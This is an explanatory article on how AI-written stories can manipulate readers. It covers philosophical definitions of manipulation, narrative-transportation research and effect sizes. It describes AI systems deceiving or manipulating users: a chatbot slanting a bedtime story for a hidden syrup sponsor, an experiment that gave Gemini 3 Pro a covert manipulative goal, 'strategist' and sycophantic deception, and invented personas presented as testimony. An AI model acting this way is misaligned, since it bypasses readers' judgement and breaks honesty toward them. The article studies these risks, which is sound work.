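# Manipulation by AI storytellers: how model-written narrative can exploit readers' trust

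## What manipulation by story means when a model writes the story

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write stories on request, including bedtime tales, dramas, role-play and first-person anecdotes. A story, whether fictional or presented as true, can change what a reader believes, feels or intends to do. Researchers call this narrative persuasion. Manipulation by AI storytellers is the troubling form of it, in which a model writes a story that bypasses the reader's judgement.

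Suppose a parent asks a chatbot for a bedtime story about a girl who can't sleep. The parent doesn't know that the company running the chatbot has a deal with a firm that sells herbal sleep syrup. In the story, the girl's grandmother, who is kind, funny and always right, gives her a spoonful of syrup, and the girl sleeps. The story portrays an uncle who worries about giving syrup to children as a bit of a fool. It never states that syrup is safe for six-year-olds, but the parent finishes it slightly more inclined to think so.

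That leftover thought is a story-consistent belief: a belief about the real world that agrees with what the story implies. A story, at its simplest, is an account of events that happen to characters and follow from one another. Elkins (2026), in *The AI-Fiction Paradox*, adds that in fiction the events should feel surprising as they arrive and inevitable in hindsight. If so, a plot gives a claim something that an argument has to earn. The syrup worked, and by the last page it seems bound to have worked, and the parent has met no premise to dispute. (Absorption in the events and sympathy with a character, which psychologists study as transportation and identification, presumably help.)

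### Persuasion, deception, manipulation

Google DeepMind's research on AI manipulation builds on definitions from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines persuasion as influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could, at least in theory, resist, which separates it from coercion. Persuasive output can be rational or manipulative, and both kinds are likely to change or reinforce what people believe, prefer or do. Rationally persuasive output works by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of people's decisions. Deception is manipulation that instils false beliefs.

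The clause about degrading decisions matters for stories because nearly every story appeals to feeling, and El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good deliberation takes in relevant emotional information. A sad story about a child and a garden pond may help a parent see that the pond needs a fence. So emotion can't be what distinguishes manipulative stories. Neither can falsehood, because fiction consists largely of false sentences that deceive nobody, and the syrup story can mislead without a single false sentence about syrup. *Manipulation and Deception* (Cohen, 2018) argues for a category of manipulations that cause false beliefs but don't count as deception.

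Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as influence that people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. That definition fits the syrup story, but Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* collects cases against it. In one, a father keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York, until she cancels the trip. His guilt trip may be obvious to her, but it still works. Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to stay hidden, then nobody has manipulated a target who sees through the attempt, and a target who fails to see through it starts to look partly at fault.

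The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes Robert Noggle's view that manipulation is a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone's mental states fall short of the standards for them. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should fit the situation. This account applies to narrative better than the others because a writer can influence readers' beliefs, attention and emotions. Emotional framing, which means arranging the same content to evoke a chosen emotion, goes wrong when the emotion doesn't fit. Selective detail leads readers to a conclusion by choosing what to tell, dwell on or leave out, and it goes wrong when it draws attention away from what matters. For example, the uncle's worry gets one comic line, although it was what the parent most needed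 to think about in the story.

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons the person has to do so. By this definition, a company that puts grandmothers into its stories only because they increase syrup sales is manipulative, even if the syrup is excellent and a parent has good reason to buy it.

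Readers cannot always identify manipulation from the text alone. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, notes that the sentence "you promised to give it to me!" can belong to a guilt trip or to an innocent conversation. To tell which, a reader needs to know something about where the words came from.

### Process harm and outcome harm

Suppose the syrup is flavoured water. The parent buys a bottle, the child sleeps no better, and nobody falls ill. El-Sayed and colleagues would still count this as process harm, which is the damage a manipulative method does to a person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from the changed belief or action, and it can occur without manipulation. In one of their examples, an AI system uses rational persuasion to get someone to eat more healthily, and the person develops an eating disorder.

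Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that manipulation always does process harm, while outcome harm depends on whether the attempt succeeds and whether the change is bad for the person. Their experiments at Google DeepMind therefore measure both how often a model uses manipulative techniques (propensity) and how much people's beliefs or actions change (efficacy).

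Not everyone agrees that manipulation is always wrong. In a 2025 book discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen argues that it isn't even typically bad, since so much of it merely smooths over social awkwardness. A more common view is that manipulation is presumptively wrong, but that good enough reasons can outweigh the wrong and that in some settings, possibly including drama, the presumption doesn't apply at all.

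### Where a slant comes from

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next, based on all the text in its input. That input usually includes more than the user's message. The operator of a chatbot can place a system prompt ahead of the conversation, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see. Developers have also already shaped how the model writes by training it on enormous amounts of text, then on answers that people have written and on people's rankings of the model's own output. All of this affects the fiction it writes. Elkins reports that the same model produces markedly different fiction depending on the prompting, the workflow and how the writer accesses it.

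So the same slanted story can have quite different origins. The innocent one is the user's own request: a parent who asks for a tale that makes medicine seem fun has received what they ordered. (If that parent posts the tale for other families as a true account, those families are in a different position. For them the slant is somebody else's.)

The syrup company's case involves a third party's hidden instruction. Akbulut and colleagues set up this situation by giving Google's model Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in its system prompt. In one condition, they also directed the model to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone, but otherwise let it choose its methods. Participants talked with the model rather than reading stories, but an operator could direct a story the same way.

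Training can also leave a model with biases that nobody intended. Elkins describes a study in which Jill Walker Rettberg and Hermann Wigers collected 11,800 stories from GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model. In nearly all of them, whatever the country, the main character has stayed in a small town or returned to one, and solves a modest problem by reviving old customs and bringing the neighbours together for something like a festival. One such story is harmless, but thousands of them add up to an outlook on change and conflict that probably nobody at OpenAI chose. Elkins suspects that safety training and a commercial preference for broadly acceptable text contribute, but offers this only as a hypothesis.

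Models could pick up worse habits in the same way. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that models learn to imitate human writing, some of which is manipulative. Training on approval, clicks or watch time can also favour manipulation, because manipulating people is one way to get them.

The remaining possibility is that the model pursues an aim of its own. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) separates "strategists", systems that deceive because they have worked out that it promotes a goal, from "sycophants" that tell users what they want to hear and "mimics" that repeat errors in their training data. Only strategists have an aim of their own. A later survey, *AI Deception* (2025), describes deception for a system's own benefit as an empirically demonstrated risk in language models and AI agents. Still, a slanted bedtime story would be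 weak evidence of such an aim, since a cliché from the training data or a line in the system prompt could produce the same text. Carroll and colleagues suggest looking for signs of planning, such as a system adapting its behaviour to keep its influence on a person. It would be much more worrying if readers stopped liking grandmothers and a model with no instruction about syrup gave the bottle to a beloved teacher instead.

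### Does manipulation need intent?

On many accounts, manipulation requires intent. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes Noggle's account as the most significant of this type. It holds that a manipulator intentionally influences someone's attitudes for the worse. If that is right, the small-town stories can't be manipulative, whatever their effect on readers, because nobody is trying to influence anyone.

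Klenk gives a good example for the other side. A website owner runs an automated test that tries several designs and installs whichever sells best, and the winner turns out to be a well-known trick on customers. The owner wanted sales and never meant to trick anybody. A story app that automatically kept the endings that brought readers back would be a similar case. The philosopher Marcia Baron would require only that a manipulator aim to get people to do something and be reckless about how.

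Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines both terms without requiring intent. A statement is deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions (roughly, with the relevant information and time to weigh it), and manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) keeps intent but looks for it in the people behind the product, so a chatbot has an intention to manipulate if its designer had one. The paper concedes that this gets complicated once a system acts independently of its designer.

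Defining manipulation without intent also has a drawback. Klenk's account can cover automated systems, because a means of influence can have a function that nobody consciously gave it. But Klenk admits that the account then risks classing generative AI as manipulative by nature, because text prediction isn't aimed at revealing reasons. The definition would be useless if it applied to every output.

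Much of the dispute eases once we separate the question of what a story does to its reader's reasoning from the question of who is to blame. For the first question, manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning. A hidden aim is a common sign of it but not a requirement. The parent with a mistaken idea about syrup is no better off if the idea came from a quirk of training. For the second question, intent and recklessness plainly matter. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers stay responsible for safety however one describes the system's "intent".

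### Readers who ask for it

Audiences pay playwrights and novelists to play on their emotions, and someone who asks a chatbot for a sad story likewise has little reason to object to being saddened. Carroll and colleagues mention the known problem that one broad definition of manipulation might wrongly label a story as harmful because it plays on emotions. El-Sayed and colleagues observe that people also seek out persuasion, for example from coaching and weight-management services. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) takes up the media scholar Simone Natale's idea that users have a part in their own deception.

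This is right about most stories, and an account of manipulation that condemns *King Lear* is mistaken. But people can only consent to what they know about. The parent who agreed to a story that would leave a child feeling sleepy and safe did not agree to an advertisement.

Readers must also know that a story is fiction to consent to it as fiction. Suppose a model answers a question about sleep by describing how its own daughter used to lie awake. The model is using an invented persona, a made-up human identity and life history that it presents as its own, and the reader takes the story as testimony. Something similar can happen in a story the reader knows is fiction, when a character mentions a dose or a law and the reader reasonably assumes that the writer has checked it.

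Disclosure alone doesn't determine whether an influence is manipulative, though. Klenk imagines Zaire, an online marketer who knows exactly why she keeps seeing advertisements for baby products as she nears thirty, but begins to doubt her plans anyway. A better test is whether the reader would reject the influence if they understood it, which is close to Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions. A parent who learned about the deal with the syrup firm, and why the story makes the uncle a fool, would presumably want their old opinion of syrup back, but theatre-goers wouldn't mind learning that the playwright killed the daughter to make them cry.

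The test is hard to apply because people differ in what they would reject. Klenk also raises the possibility that an AI system could shift its users' views of what counts as manipulation.

Human authors also have sponsors and hidden agendas, but Tarsney thinks AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to one another. One reason to agree is that a model can write a different story for every reader, which nobody else may ever see, whereas a published novel has reviewers and readers who discuss it. Elkins warns of personalised narratives that serve hidden agendas, but regards the "eerie placidity" of current AI fiction as an accidental safeguard.

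### How researchers measure an effect

Experiments typically compare people who read a story with people who read something else or nothing. The results show that readers changed their minds, but not whether manipulation was the cause. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because good arguments and manipulative cues may both have contributed.

The simplest measure is the change in percentage points. If 20% of the comparison group and 30% of the story's readers buy the syrup, the increase is 10 percentage points, or 50% in relative terms.

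Studies measure attitudes on different scales, so researchers often report a standardised difference, which is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). If readers of the story average 56 out of 100 on "syrup is safe", the comparison group averages 50, and the standard deviation is 24, the standardised difference is 6/24, or 0.25. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average reader of the story then scores higher than about 60% of the comparison group.

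An odds ratio compares odds, meaning the share of people who act divided by the share who don't. If the share of readers who buy rises from 20% to 30%, the odds rise from 0.25 (0.20/0.80) to about 0.43 (0.30/0.70). Dividing 0.43 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of about 1.7, even though readers are only 1.5 times as likely to buy. The ratio also depends heavily on the starting point. A 10-point rise gives a ratio of about 1.5 when it starts at 45% and about 6.7 when it starts at 2%.

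## How stories change beliefs: theory and experiments with human-written stories

Psychologists developed the main theories of narrative persuasion before chatbots wrote fiction, and tested them on stories and films by human authors. The theories describe how a parent with no opinion about sleep syrup could form one while reading a bedtime story. Experiments support some steps in this process fairly well, but other steps are closer to plausible guesses.

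### From the page to a belief

To follow the syrup story, the parent has to build a mental model of who is there, what they want and what caused what. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024), a review of the field, names cause-and-effect links as one of the key elements of a narrative, and those links can account for much of a story's persuasive effect. The plot makes sense only if the syrup helped, so the parent supplies that claim just by understanding what happened.

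If the story is good, the parent also becomes absorbed in it. In 1993 the psychologist Richard Gerrig compared this to a journey in which a traveller goes some distance from home, loses touch with parts of it, and comes back somewhat changed. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, developed the metaphor into a theory of transportation, a state in which attention, mental imagery and feeling are focused on the story's events. A transported reader may not notice somebody walking into the room. More importantly, facts that contradict the story may not come to mind. The parent might know that a pharmacist once advised against such syrups for small children, but not think of it while reading about the grandmother looking for the spoon.

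Readers also identify with characters. In 2001, the communication researcher Jonathan Cohen described identification as a process in which people temporarily lose awareness of themselves and connect with a character's thoughts and feelings. The parent, like the grandmother, wants the girl to sleep, and feels relieved when she does.

All this reduces counterarguing, which is silently raising objections to a message while taking it in. Green and Brock draw on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's proposal that people believe what they read by default and that disbelieving is a separate step that takes effort. An absorbed reader has little attention left for that step and little wish to interrupt an enjoyable story. Stories also give readers few reminders to be critical, because they tend to imply their claims and are usually presented as entertainment.

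Green and Brock suggest that beliefs can outlast a story because vivid scenes leave memories resembling those of real events, which people may later treat as experience. Green and Appel also describe work by Hamby and colleagues on "retrospective reflection", in which a story calls up personal memories that seem to confirm it. For example, a parent might remember being given something sweet by their own grandmother and count both the memory and the story as evidence for syrup, though neither is good evidence.

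Actual reading is less orderly than this sequence. In one study that Green and Appel discuss, Bezdek and Gerrig used reaction times and memory tests to track viewers' attention during film excerpts, and found that attention rose and fell with the suspense. In another, Tchernev and colleagues found that more transported people thought *more* about themselves and the real world. This counts somewhat against the claim that transported readers lose touch with what they know. Perhaps they keep thinking about reality but mostly recall the parts that agree with the story, which would be just as useful to a manipulator.

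### Absorption, characters or disguise

The theories differ mainly in which of these steps they treat as the important one.

These theories all react to an older one, the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in the 1980s. In this model, people sometimes think hard about a message's arguments, and the resulting change of mind tends to last. At other times they rely on shallow cues, such as whether the speaker seems credible, and the change tends to fade. Neither process seems much like reading a novel. Someone weighing an argument draws on their own opinions and knowledge, whereas Green and Brock's transported reader concentrates on the story.

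According to Green and Brock, that concentration can change beliefs by suppressing objections, making the events feel like experience, and creating strong feelings about characters whose opinions then influence readers. Their later version of the theory is called the transportation-imagery model because it gives special importance to vivid mental pictures (Isberner, Richter and colleagues, 2018, *Empowering Stories*).

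Michael Slater and Donna Rouner's extended elaboration likelihood model, from 2002, gives characters a larger role. As Adornetti (2023) summarises it in *Investigating conspiracy theories in the light of narrative persuasion*, people who identify with a character see events from that character's point of view and so come to share the character's beliefs. Identification often accompanies transportation, but the two are distinct. Suppose two parents find the syrup story equally gripping, but one sides with the grandmother and the other with the worried uncle. If persuasion depends on transportation, both should come away more favourable to syrup, but if it depends on identification, the second parent may come away more suspicious of it.

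Emily Moyer-Gusé's account, from 2008, starts from people's resistance to persuasion. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, lay out the reasoning. People who feel pressed to change their minds tend to push back, a response that psychologists call reactance, and the usual way to push back is to counterargue. Absorption can prevent this because a reader caught up in the plot doesn't notice that anyone is trying to persuade them. Closeness to a character can prevent it in another way, by creating trust. Of all these accounts, Moyer-Gusé's comes nearest to describing manipulation, since in it the story succeeds by getting past a person's defences. (It also describes plenty of well-meant television drama about HIV, so getting past defences can't be the whole of what makes a story objectionable.)

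Winkler and colleagues have added emotional shifts to the list, meaning changes in what the reader feels as the plot unfolds, such as from fear to relief. The idea is that these shifts might engage a reader more than a single sustained mood. Their effect is hard to isolate because a writer who changes the emotional course of a story usually changes its events too. Green and Brock, for example, rewrote a story about a murdered child so that, instead of being killed, she gets the giggles from a clown blowing bubbles. Among 38 students, the average transportation score fell from about 74 to 62 on a scale from 15 to 105. The new version had less fear in it but also much less at stake, so either change could have lowered the score.

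### Green and Brock's experiments

Green and Brock's research centres on "Murder at the Mall", a story they adapted from a passage in Sherwin Nuland's non-fiction bestseller *How We Die*. In the story, a psychiatric patient stabs a girl called Katie to death at a shopping mall, where she has gone with her older sister. Nuland wanted to explain what happens to a dying body, so the text never argues that malls are dangerous or that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. Readers could only infer those beliefs from the events.

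In the first experiment, 97 students read the story, then answered questions about such beliefs and filled in a 15-item transportation scale, with statements like "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it." Green and Brock split the readers at the median transportation score. The more transported half thought violence was more common, averaging 11.35 against 10.26 on an index built from two questions about how often stabbings happen. They also leaned further towards restricting psychiatric patients' freedom, scoring 95.93 against 87.45 out of 120, though that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a third experiment, with 274 students, more transported readers again thought violence was more common, and this time they also saw the world as less just. Across the studies of this story, the gap on violence was roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard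 deviations.

Green and Brock asked the students to list their thoughts while reading, intending to sort these into agreement and disagreement, as persuasion researchers normally do. They couldn't, because hardly anyone commented on mall safety either way. Students wrote things like "Horrifying" or worried about the sister. So in the second experiment, with 69 students, Green and Brock invented a different test. Readers went back through the story and circled "Pinocchios", anything that contradicted a fact or didn't make sense. Highly transported readers circled about 4 passages on average, and the others circled about 10.5.

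This fits only loosely with the idea that absorption suppresses objections. The students circled false notes after they had finished reading, and a false note in the plot isn't an objection to what the plot implies. A reader could find every line believable and still think that one murder is no evidence about malls in general. The sample was also too small for Green and Brock to test whether less fault-finding led to more belief.

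In every experiment, they also varied whether the story was presented as fact or fiction. Some students read that it came from a newspaper and others that it came from a fiction magazine. In the third experiment, another group read that it was a physician's dream. The labels made no consistent difference to transportation or beliefs. Students may have forgotten them, since about a third of those in the third experiment later got the story's status wrong. So in the fourth experiment, students had to mark whether the story was fact or fiction before they started. Almost all of them remembered the label, but it still had no detectable effect.

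This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that knowing a story is fiction protects readers, but it doesn't prove that fact and fiction persuade equally. The fourth experiment had a little over 80 readers per label, too few to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation more than half the time. When Green and Brock looked only at readers in the second experiment who remembered the label correctly, those who read the version labeled as true held more story-consistent beliefs on two of the measures. In the first experiment, the only such difference was in the opposite direction.

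In the fourth experiment, Green and Brock also tried to show that transportation causes belief. They used a gentler story, "Two Were Left", in which a starving boy and his dog are stranded on an iceberg and neither can bring himself to kill the other. They told some students to read normally and others to look for words too hard for a child in the fourth grade (about nine or ten years old). Looking for hard words lowered the average transportation score from 63.8 to 59.0 and reduced agreement with beliefs that suited the story, such as that one should be ready to die for one's best friend. On a seven-point scale of agreement, normal readers averaged 4.86, students looking for hard words 4.65, and students who had read an unrelated story or nothing 4.50.

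The story shifted the beliefs of people who read it normally by about 0.6 of a standard deviation compared with people who hadn't read it, and distraction removed more than half of that effect. But 99 of the 135 students in the comparison group answered the questions at the end of a different study, so they may have differed from the readers in other ways. The distracted readers, who were hunting for hard words, might also have understood the story less well. When Green and Brock adjusted for a short comprehension test, the effect of the instructions on beliefs was no longer statistically significant, but it remained significant when they measured comprehension by what readers wrote about the story.

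### False claims, two weeks later

A belief about loyalty is hard to call true or false. In 1991, Gerrig and Deborah Prentice tested claims that are easier to judge, using a story called "The Kidnapping" whose characters make remarks about the real world in conversation. Some of the remarks are absurd, for instance that most mental illness is contagious or that brushing your teeth is bad for them. Readers who had read the false version of a claim later took longer to judge whether the claim was true.

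In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, Appel and Richter (2007) reused this story to test how its effect on beliefs changes over time. They translated it into German, moved it to Heidelberg and added a love story to make it more like literature. The characters made 16 factual assertions, eight true and eight false, and a second version of the story made the true ones false and the false ones true. Fifty-eight participants read one of the two versions, while 23 read an excerpt from an unrelated novel. Half rated their agreement with statements such as "exercise strengthens your heart and lungs" immediately, and the other half two weeks later.

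People who read the false version of a claim agreed with the truth less than the comparison group did. The difference was 0.34 points on a nine-point scale immediately after reading and 0.61 points two weeks later. Reading the true version made little difference, presumably because most people already believed, for example, that exercise is good for the heart.

Psychologists call growth of this kind a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people discount a message because of its source, then forget the source faster than the content. Someone who reads in a novel that exercise weakens the heart may dismiss it as the opinion of a silly character. Two weeks later they vaguely remember hearing something bad about exercise, but not who said it. The standard elaboration likelihood model would predict that the effect shrinks over time, since people rarely think hard about passing remarks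 in a story.

The evidence that the effect lasted is stronger than the evidence that it grew. Appel and Richter measured different people at the two times, about 29 in each group, and the increase from 0.34 to 0.61 isn't much larger than chance could produce. Their statistically significant result concerns the gap between true and false claims, which widened partly because readers of the true versions moved slightly the other way. They also report that people became less sure of their answers after reading false claims and regained their confidence within two weeks, but that change over time was not statistically significant. They acknowledge that they did not check whether readers had forgotten where the claims came from.

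Even so, an average shift of half a point two weeks after a single reading is considerable on matters as settled as the benefits of exercise. Most claims that someone might put in a slanted story would be less familiar, so readers would have less knowledge to weigh against them.

### How large is the effect?

The result of a single experiment depends heavily on the story used, so meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, give a better estimate of how much stories change beliefs. That estimate depends on what the story is compared with.

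Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, combined 37 studies of beliefs, covering 7,376 people, and 40 studies of attitudes, covering 7,132. The correlation with reading a story was 0.17 for story-consistent beliefs and 0.19 for attitudes, where 0 would mean that the story made no difference. Effects on intentions were similar, and the effect on behaviour was slightly larger but came from only five studies. The comparison groups included people who had received no message at all, so these results mostly show whether a story has any effect.

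Oschatz and Marker examined whether a story persuades people more than a plain message on the same subject, such as a brochure giving reasons. They found 14 experiments that measured persuasion both immediately and at a later follow-up. Overall, stories were more persuasive by 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.16 at follow-up. The table converts Braddock and Dillard's correlations into approximate standardised differences to put both sets of results on the same scale.

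| Outcome | Story against various controls, often no message (Braddock and Dillard) | Story against plain message, immediately (Oschatz and Marker) | Story against plain message, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.35 | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Attitudes | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Intentions | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Behaviour | 0.47 | not measured | 0.15 |

A difference of 0.35 would put the average reader above about 64% of the comparison group, and a difference of 0.14 above about 56%. *The Persuasive Effects of Narrative Entertainment*, another meta-analysis, also separates the two comparisons. Any figure quoted for "the power of stories" should specify which comparison it comes from.

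The smaller figures are the relevant ones for someone choosing between a story and a leaflet. The larger figures may be more relevant to the syrup company in the bedtime story, because its realistic alternative to a covert story may be saying nothing. If a chatbot interrupted bedtime to list the benefits of a sponsor's syrup, the parent would recognize the advertising and discount it or complain. However, the pooled studies rarely tested stories with a hidden sponsor.

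The near-zero figure for beliefs is surprising, since so much of the theory is about beliefs. It means that stories changed beliefs about as much as plain messages did, not that stories had no effect. Oschatz and Marker also didn't find that the advantage of stories grew with time, although the follow-ups came two months later on average. This isn't a direct test of Appel and Richter's sleeper effect, because the gap could stay steady while the effects of stories and plain messages both grew or both faded. But it doesn't support the idea that the effects of stories are especially lasting.

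van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues (2014), in *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model*, approached the matter from the side of absorption. van Laer and colleagues pooled 132 effect sizes from 76 published and unpublished articles to examine what goes along with transportation and what follows from it. Their analysis therefore bears on whether more absorbed people respond more strongly, and can't reveal how much a story changes people compared with no story. According to OnFiction (2014), a researchers' blog, transportation was higher among people who knew the genre, paid close attention or were easily transported in general, and also among women and people with more education. The sex difference may depend on the story. Green and Brock found one with "Murder at the Mall" in most of their samples and none with the boy and the dog.

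### Stories that didn't work, and facts that worked better

In 2018, Kenzo Nera, Myrto Pantazi and Olivier Klein tested whether watching fiction about a conspiracy makes people believe more in real ones. They showed people an episode of *The X-Files* in which the heroes uncover a global conspiracy, and asked some about their belief in conspiracies before the viewing and others after it. In both of their studies, the people who answered afterwards were no more conspiratorial than those who answered before. In the first study, those who answered before watching agreed slightly more with two conspiracy beliefs related to the episode.

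Adornetti objects that nobody measured the participants' beliefs in advance, so the groups may have differed from the start. A before-and-after measure would have improved the study. But Adornetti also notes that earlier research used a similar design, including research that found persuasion, so the objection applies equally to those results. Green and Brock's comparison between readers and non-readers had no advance measure either. A simpler reading is that *The X-Files* is a familiar show about an idea most viewers have already accepted or rejected, so one more episode changes little.

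A larger body of research on health communication has found weak effects. Shen, Sheer and Li's meta-analysis, *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (2015), covered 25 studies and 9,330 people and found an overall correlation of only 0.063, or about 0.13 standard deviations. Stories in audio and video had significant effects, while printed ones did not. Oschatz and Marker's smaller collection showed the reverse. Printed stories beat plain messages by 0.23 when measured immediately, and audiovisual stories beat them by 0.08, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. The medium may therefore matter less than either set of numbers suggests, and because chatbots mostly produce text, it would be a mistake to assume that text is harmless.

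The evidence that fiction in particular persuades people is weaker than the theories might suggest. In the seven of Oschatz and Marker's 14 studies that used fictional stories, the stories' advantage over plain messages, 0.07 at first and 0.08 later, was not statistically significant. Braddock and Dillard got mixed results on whether fictionality made a difference.

Plain information is sometimes more persuasive than a story. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials in health communication, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, and stories more on intentions. Its explanation is that beliefs and attitudes depend mostly on thinking, which statistics engage, while intentions depend more on feeling, which stories engage. On this view, a parent deciding whether syrup is safe would learn more from a table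 of side effects, but the grandmother's story might make them more likely to buy it. Oschatz and Marker's figures fit the pattern for beliefs but not for attitudes, where stories did better than plain messages. The two analyses drew on different studies and different sorts of plain message, which can range from a bare statistic to a well-written brochure.

Some attempts to identify who resists stories have also had little success. Prentice and colleagues found in 1997 that a story persuaded students less when it was set at their own university, perhaps because the familiar setting made them read more critically. Wheeler, Green and Brock tried to replicate this in 1999 but found that stories persuaded readers whatever the setting. Enjoying effortful thought, a trait called "need for cognition", doesn't seem to protect readers much either. Green and Brock, and later Appel and Richter, measured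 this trait and found that it did not protect readers from the implications or false claims in their stories.

### Does absorption cause the change?

More transported readers hold more story-consistent beliefs. It is tempting to conclude that absorption did the persuading, but the correlation has other possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that people who already agree with a story get lost in it more easily. Someone may be gripped by "Murder at the Mall" because they already think malls are dangerous. Green and Brock tested this with 50 students whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks earlier. Those beliefs did not predict transportation, but transportation was associated with changes in belief on some measures. This counts against the explanation, though the sample was small.

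Another possibility is that something else produces both absorption and belief change. Green's *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, an experiment in which 152 students read about a gay man attending his college fraternity reunion, found that people who were more transported also judged the story more realistic. Absorption may make a story seem real. Or a story that seems real may be both more absorbing and better evidence about the world, in which case readers who believe it are partly being reasonable. A correlation can't show which explanation is right, so it can't settle whether the story's influence bypasses readers' judgement.

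A small part of the correlation between transportation and belief change may also come from how transportation is measured. Readers fill in the 15-item transportation scale after the story is over, and one item is "The events in the narrative have changed my life." Another is about whether the events are relevant to the reader's everyday life. Someone whose beliefs have just shifted has a reason to score higher on both.

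To test whether transportation (absorption in a story) changes beliefs, researchers have tried to vary how absorbed readers are, but this has proved difficult. In Green and Brock's second experiment, several students told to look for hard words said they had tried but got caught up in the murder and forgot. Telling readers to immerse themselves like an actor preparing for a role failed to raise transportation. Isberner and colleagues list other experiments that changed transportation but not beliefs. They conclude that no method yet reliably alters transportation while keeping conditions otherwise comparable.

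Isberner and colleagues kept the story unchanged and showed people a good or bad review of it first. They studied how much control people believe they have over events in their own lives. In the first experiment, 77 participants read or watched Disney excerpts with either strong heroines, such as Pocahontas, or passive ones, such as Snow White. The heroine's character affected participants' sense of control only when they were strongly transported. In the second experiment, they manipulated transportation and identification, and found that both helped to explain the resulting difference in people's sense of control.

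This is better evidence of causation than a correlation would be. But besides deepening absorption, a glowing review might put readers in a generous mood or lead them to expect that the story has something worthwhile to teach. Feeling more capable after reading about a capable heroine is also quite different from believing a false claim about medicine.

Oschatz and Marker tried to estimate how much of the persuasive advantage of stories over plain messages comes from transportation, the reader's absorption in a story. Stories did transport people more (a coefficient of 0.21), but greater transportation went with only slightly more persuasion (0.05). Multiplying the two gives an effect through transportation of about 0.01, compared with 0.13 through other routes. Transportation is the explanation psychologists cite most often, yet it accounts for less than a tenth of the advantage, and most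 of the rest is still unexplained. At the later follow-up, the effect through transportation was no longer distinguishable from zero. Only seven of the studies had measured transportation or something similar, and statistical power was low, so its true share could be larger.

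## What a model can change in a story: emotion, detail and character

Nobody has established which part of a story persuades readers most. The features a writer can vary are easier to study, because researchers can compare two versions of a story without recruiting readers, but such comparisons can't show that anybody changed their mind.

### Two true stories about a library

Suppose a small town has to decide whether to move its library, and these are the facts:

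1. The library has stood on the market square since 1911.
2. Eleven steps lead up to its only door, and it has no lift.
3. The roof leaks. Repairing it and putting in a lift would cost £900,000.
4. The council proposes to move the library to an empty supermarket a mile away, all on one level, for £600,000.
5. The new library would open for 50 hours a week instead of 30.
6. No bus runs from the square to the supermarket.
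7. Vera Holt, who is 81, walks to the library every Tuesday. She can't manage a mile.
8. Leo Marsh, who is nine and uses a wheelchair, waits at the bottom of the steps while his father fetches his books.

One writer tells it like this:

> Every Tuesday, Vera Holt puts on her good coat and walks to the library on the square. She is 81, and the library has been there since before she was born. Now the council wants to take the books away to an empty supermarket a mile off. No bus goes there, and Vera can't walk that far. Last Tuesday she stayed until closing time. Outside she turned round for another look, and while she was looking, somebody switched off the lights.

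Another writer tells it like this:

> Leo Marsh, who is nine, has read every volcano book his father has carried down to him, but he has never chosen one himself. The library has eleven steps and no lift, so Leo waits outside in his wheelchair and gets wet when it rains. The library's roof leaks, so it gets wet inside too. The council has found a building with no steps, where the library could open for 50 hours a week instead of 30. On Saturday Leo pressed his nose to the glass and worked out where the volcano books would go.

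Even if the small details, such as the coat and the volcanoes, are also true, Vera's story still discourages the move and Leo's encourages it.

| | Vera's story | Leo's story |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional wording | "good coat", "take the books away" | "never chosen one himself", "he gets wet" |
| Facts left out | The steps, the roof, the costs, the longer hours, Leo | The building's age, the distance, the missing bus, the costs, Vera |
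| Order of events | Her routine comes first, so the plan arrives as a threat | The steps come first, so the plan arrives as a rescue |
| Point of view | Someone who would lose her library | Someone who would gain one |
| Ending | The lights go out | The volcano books have a place |

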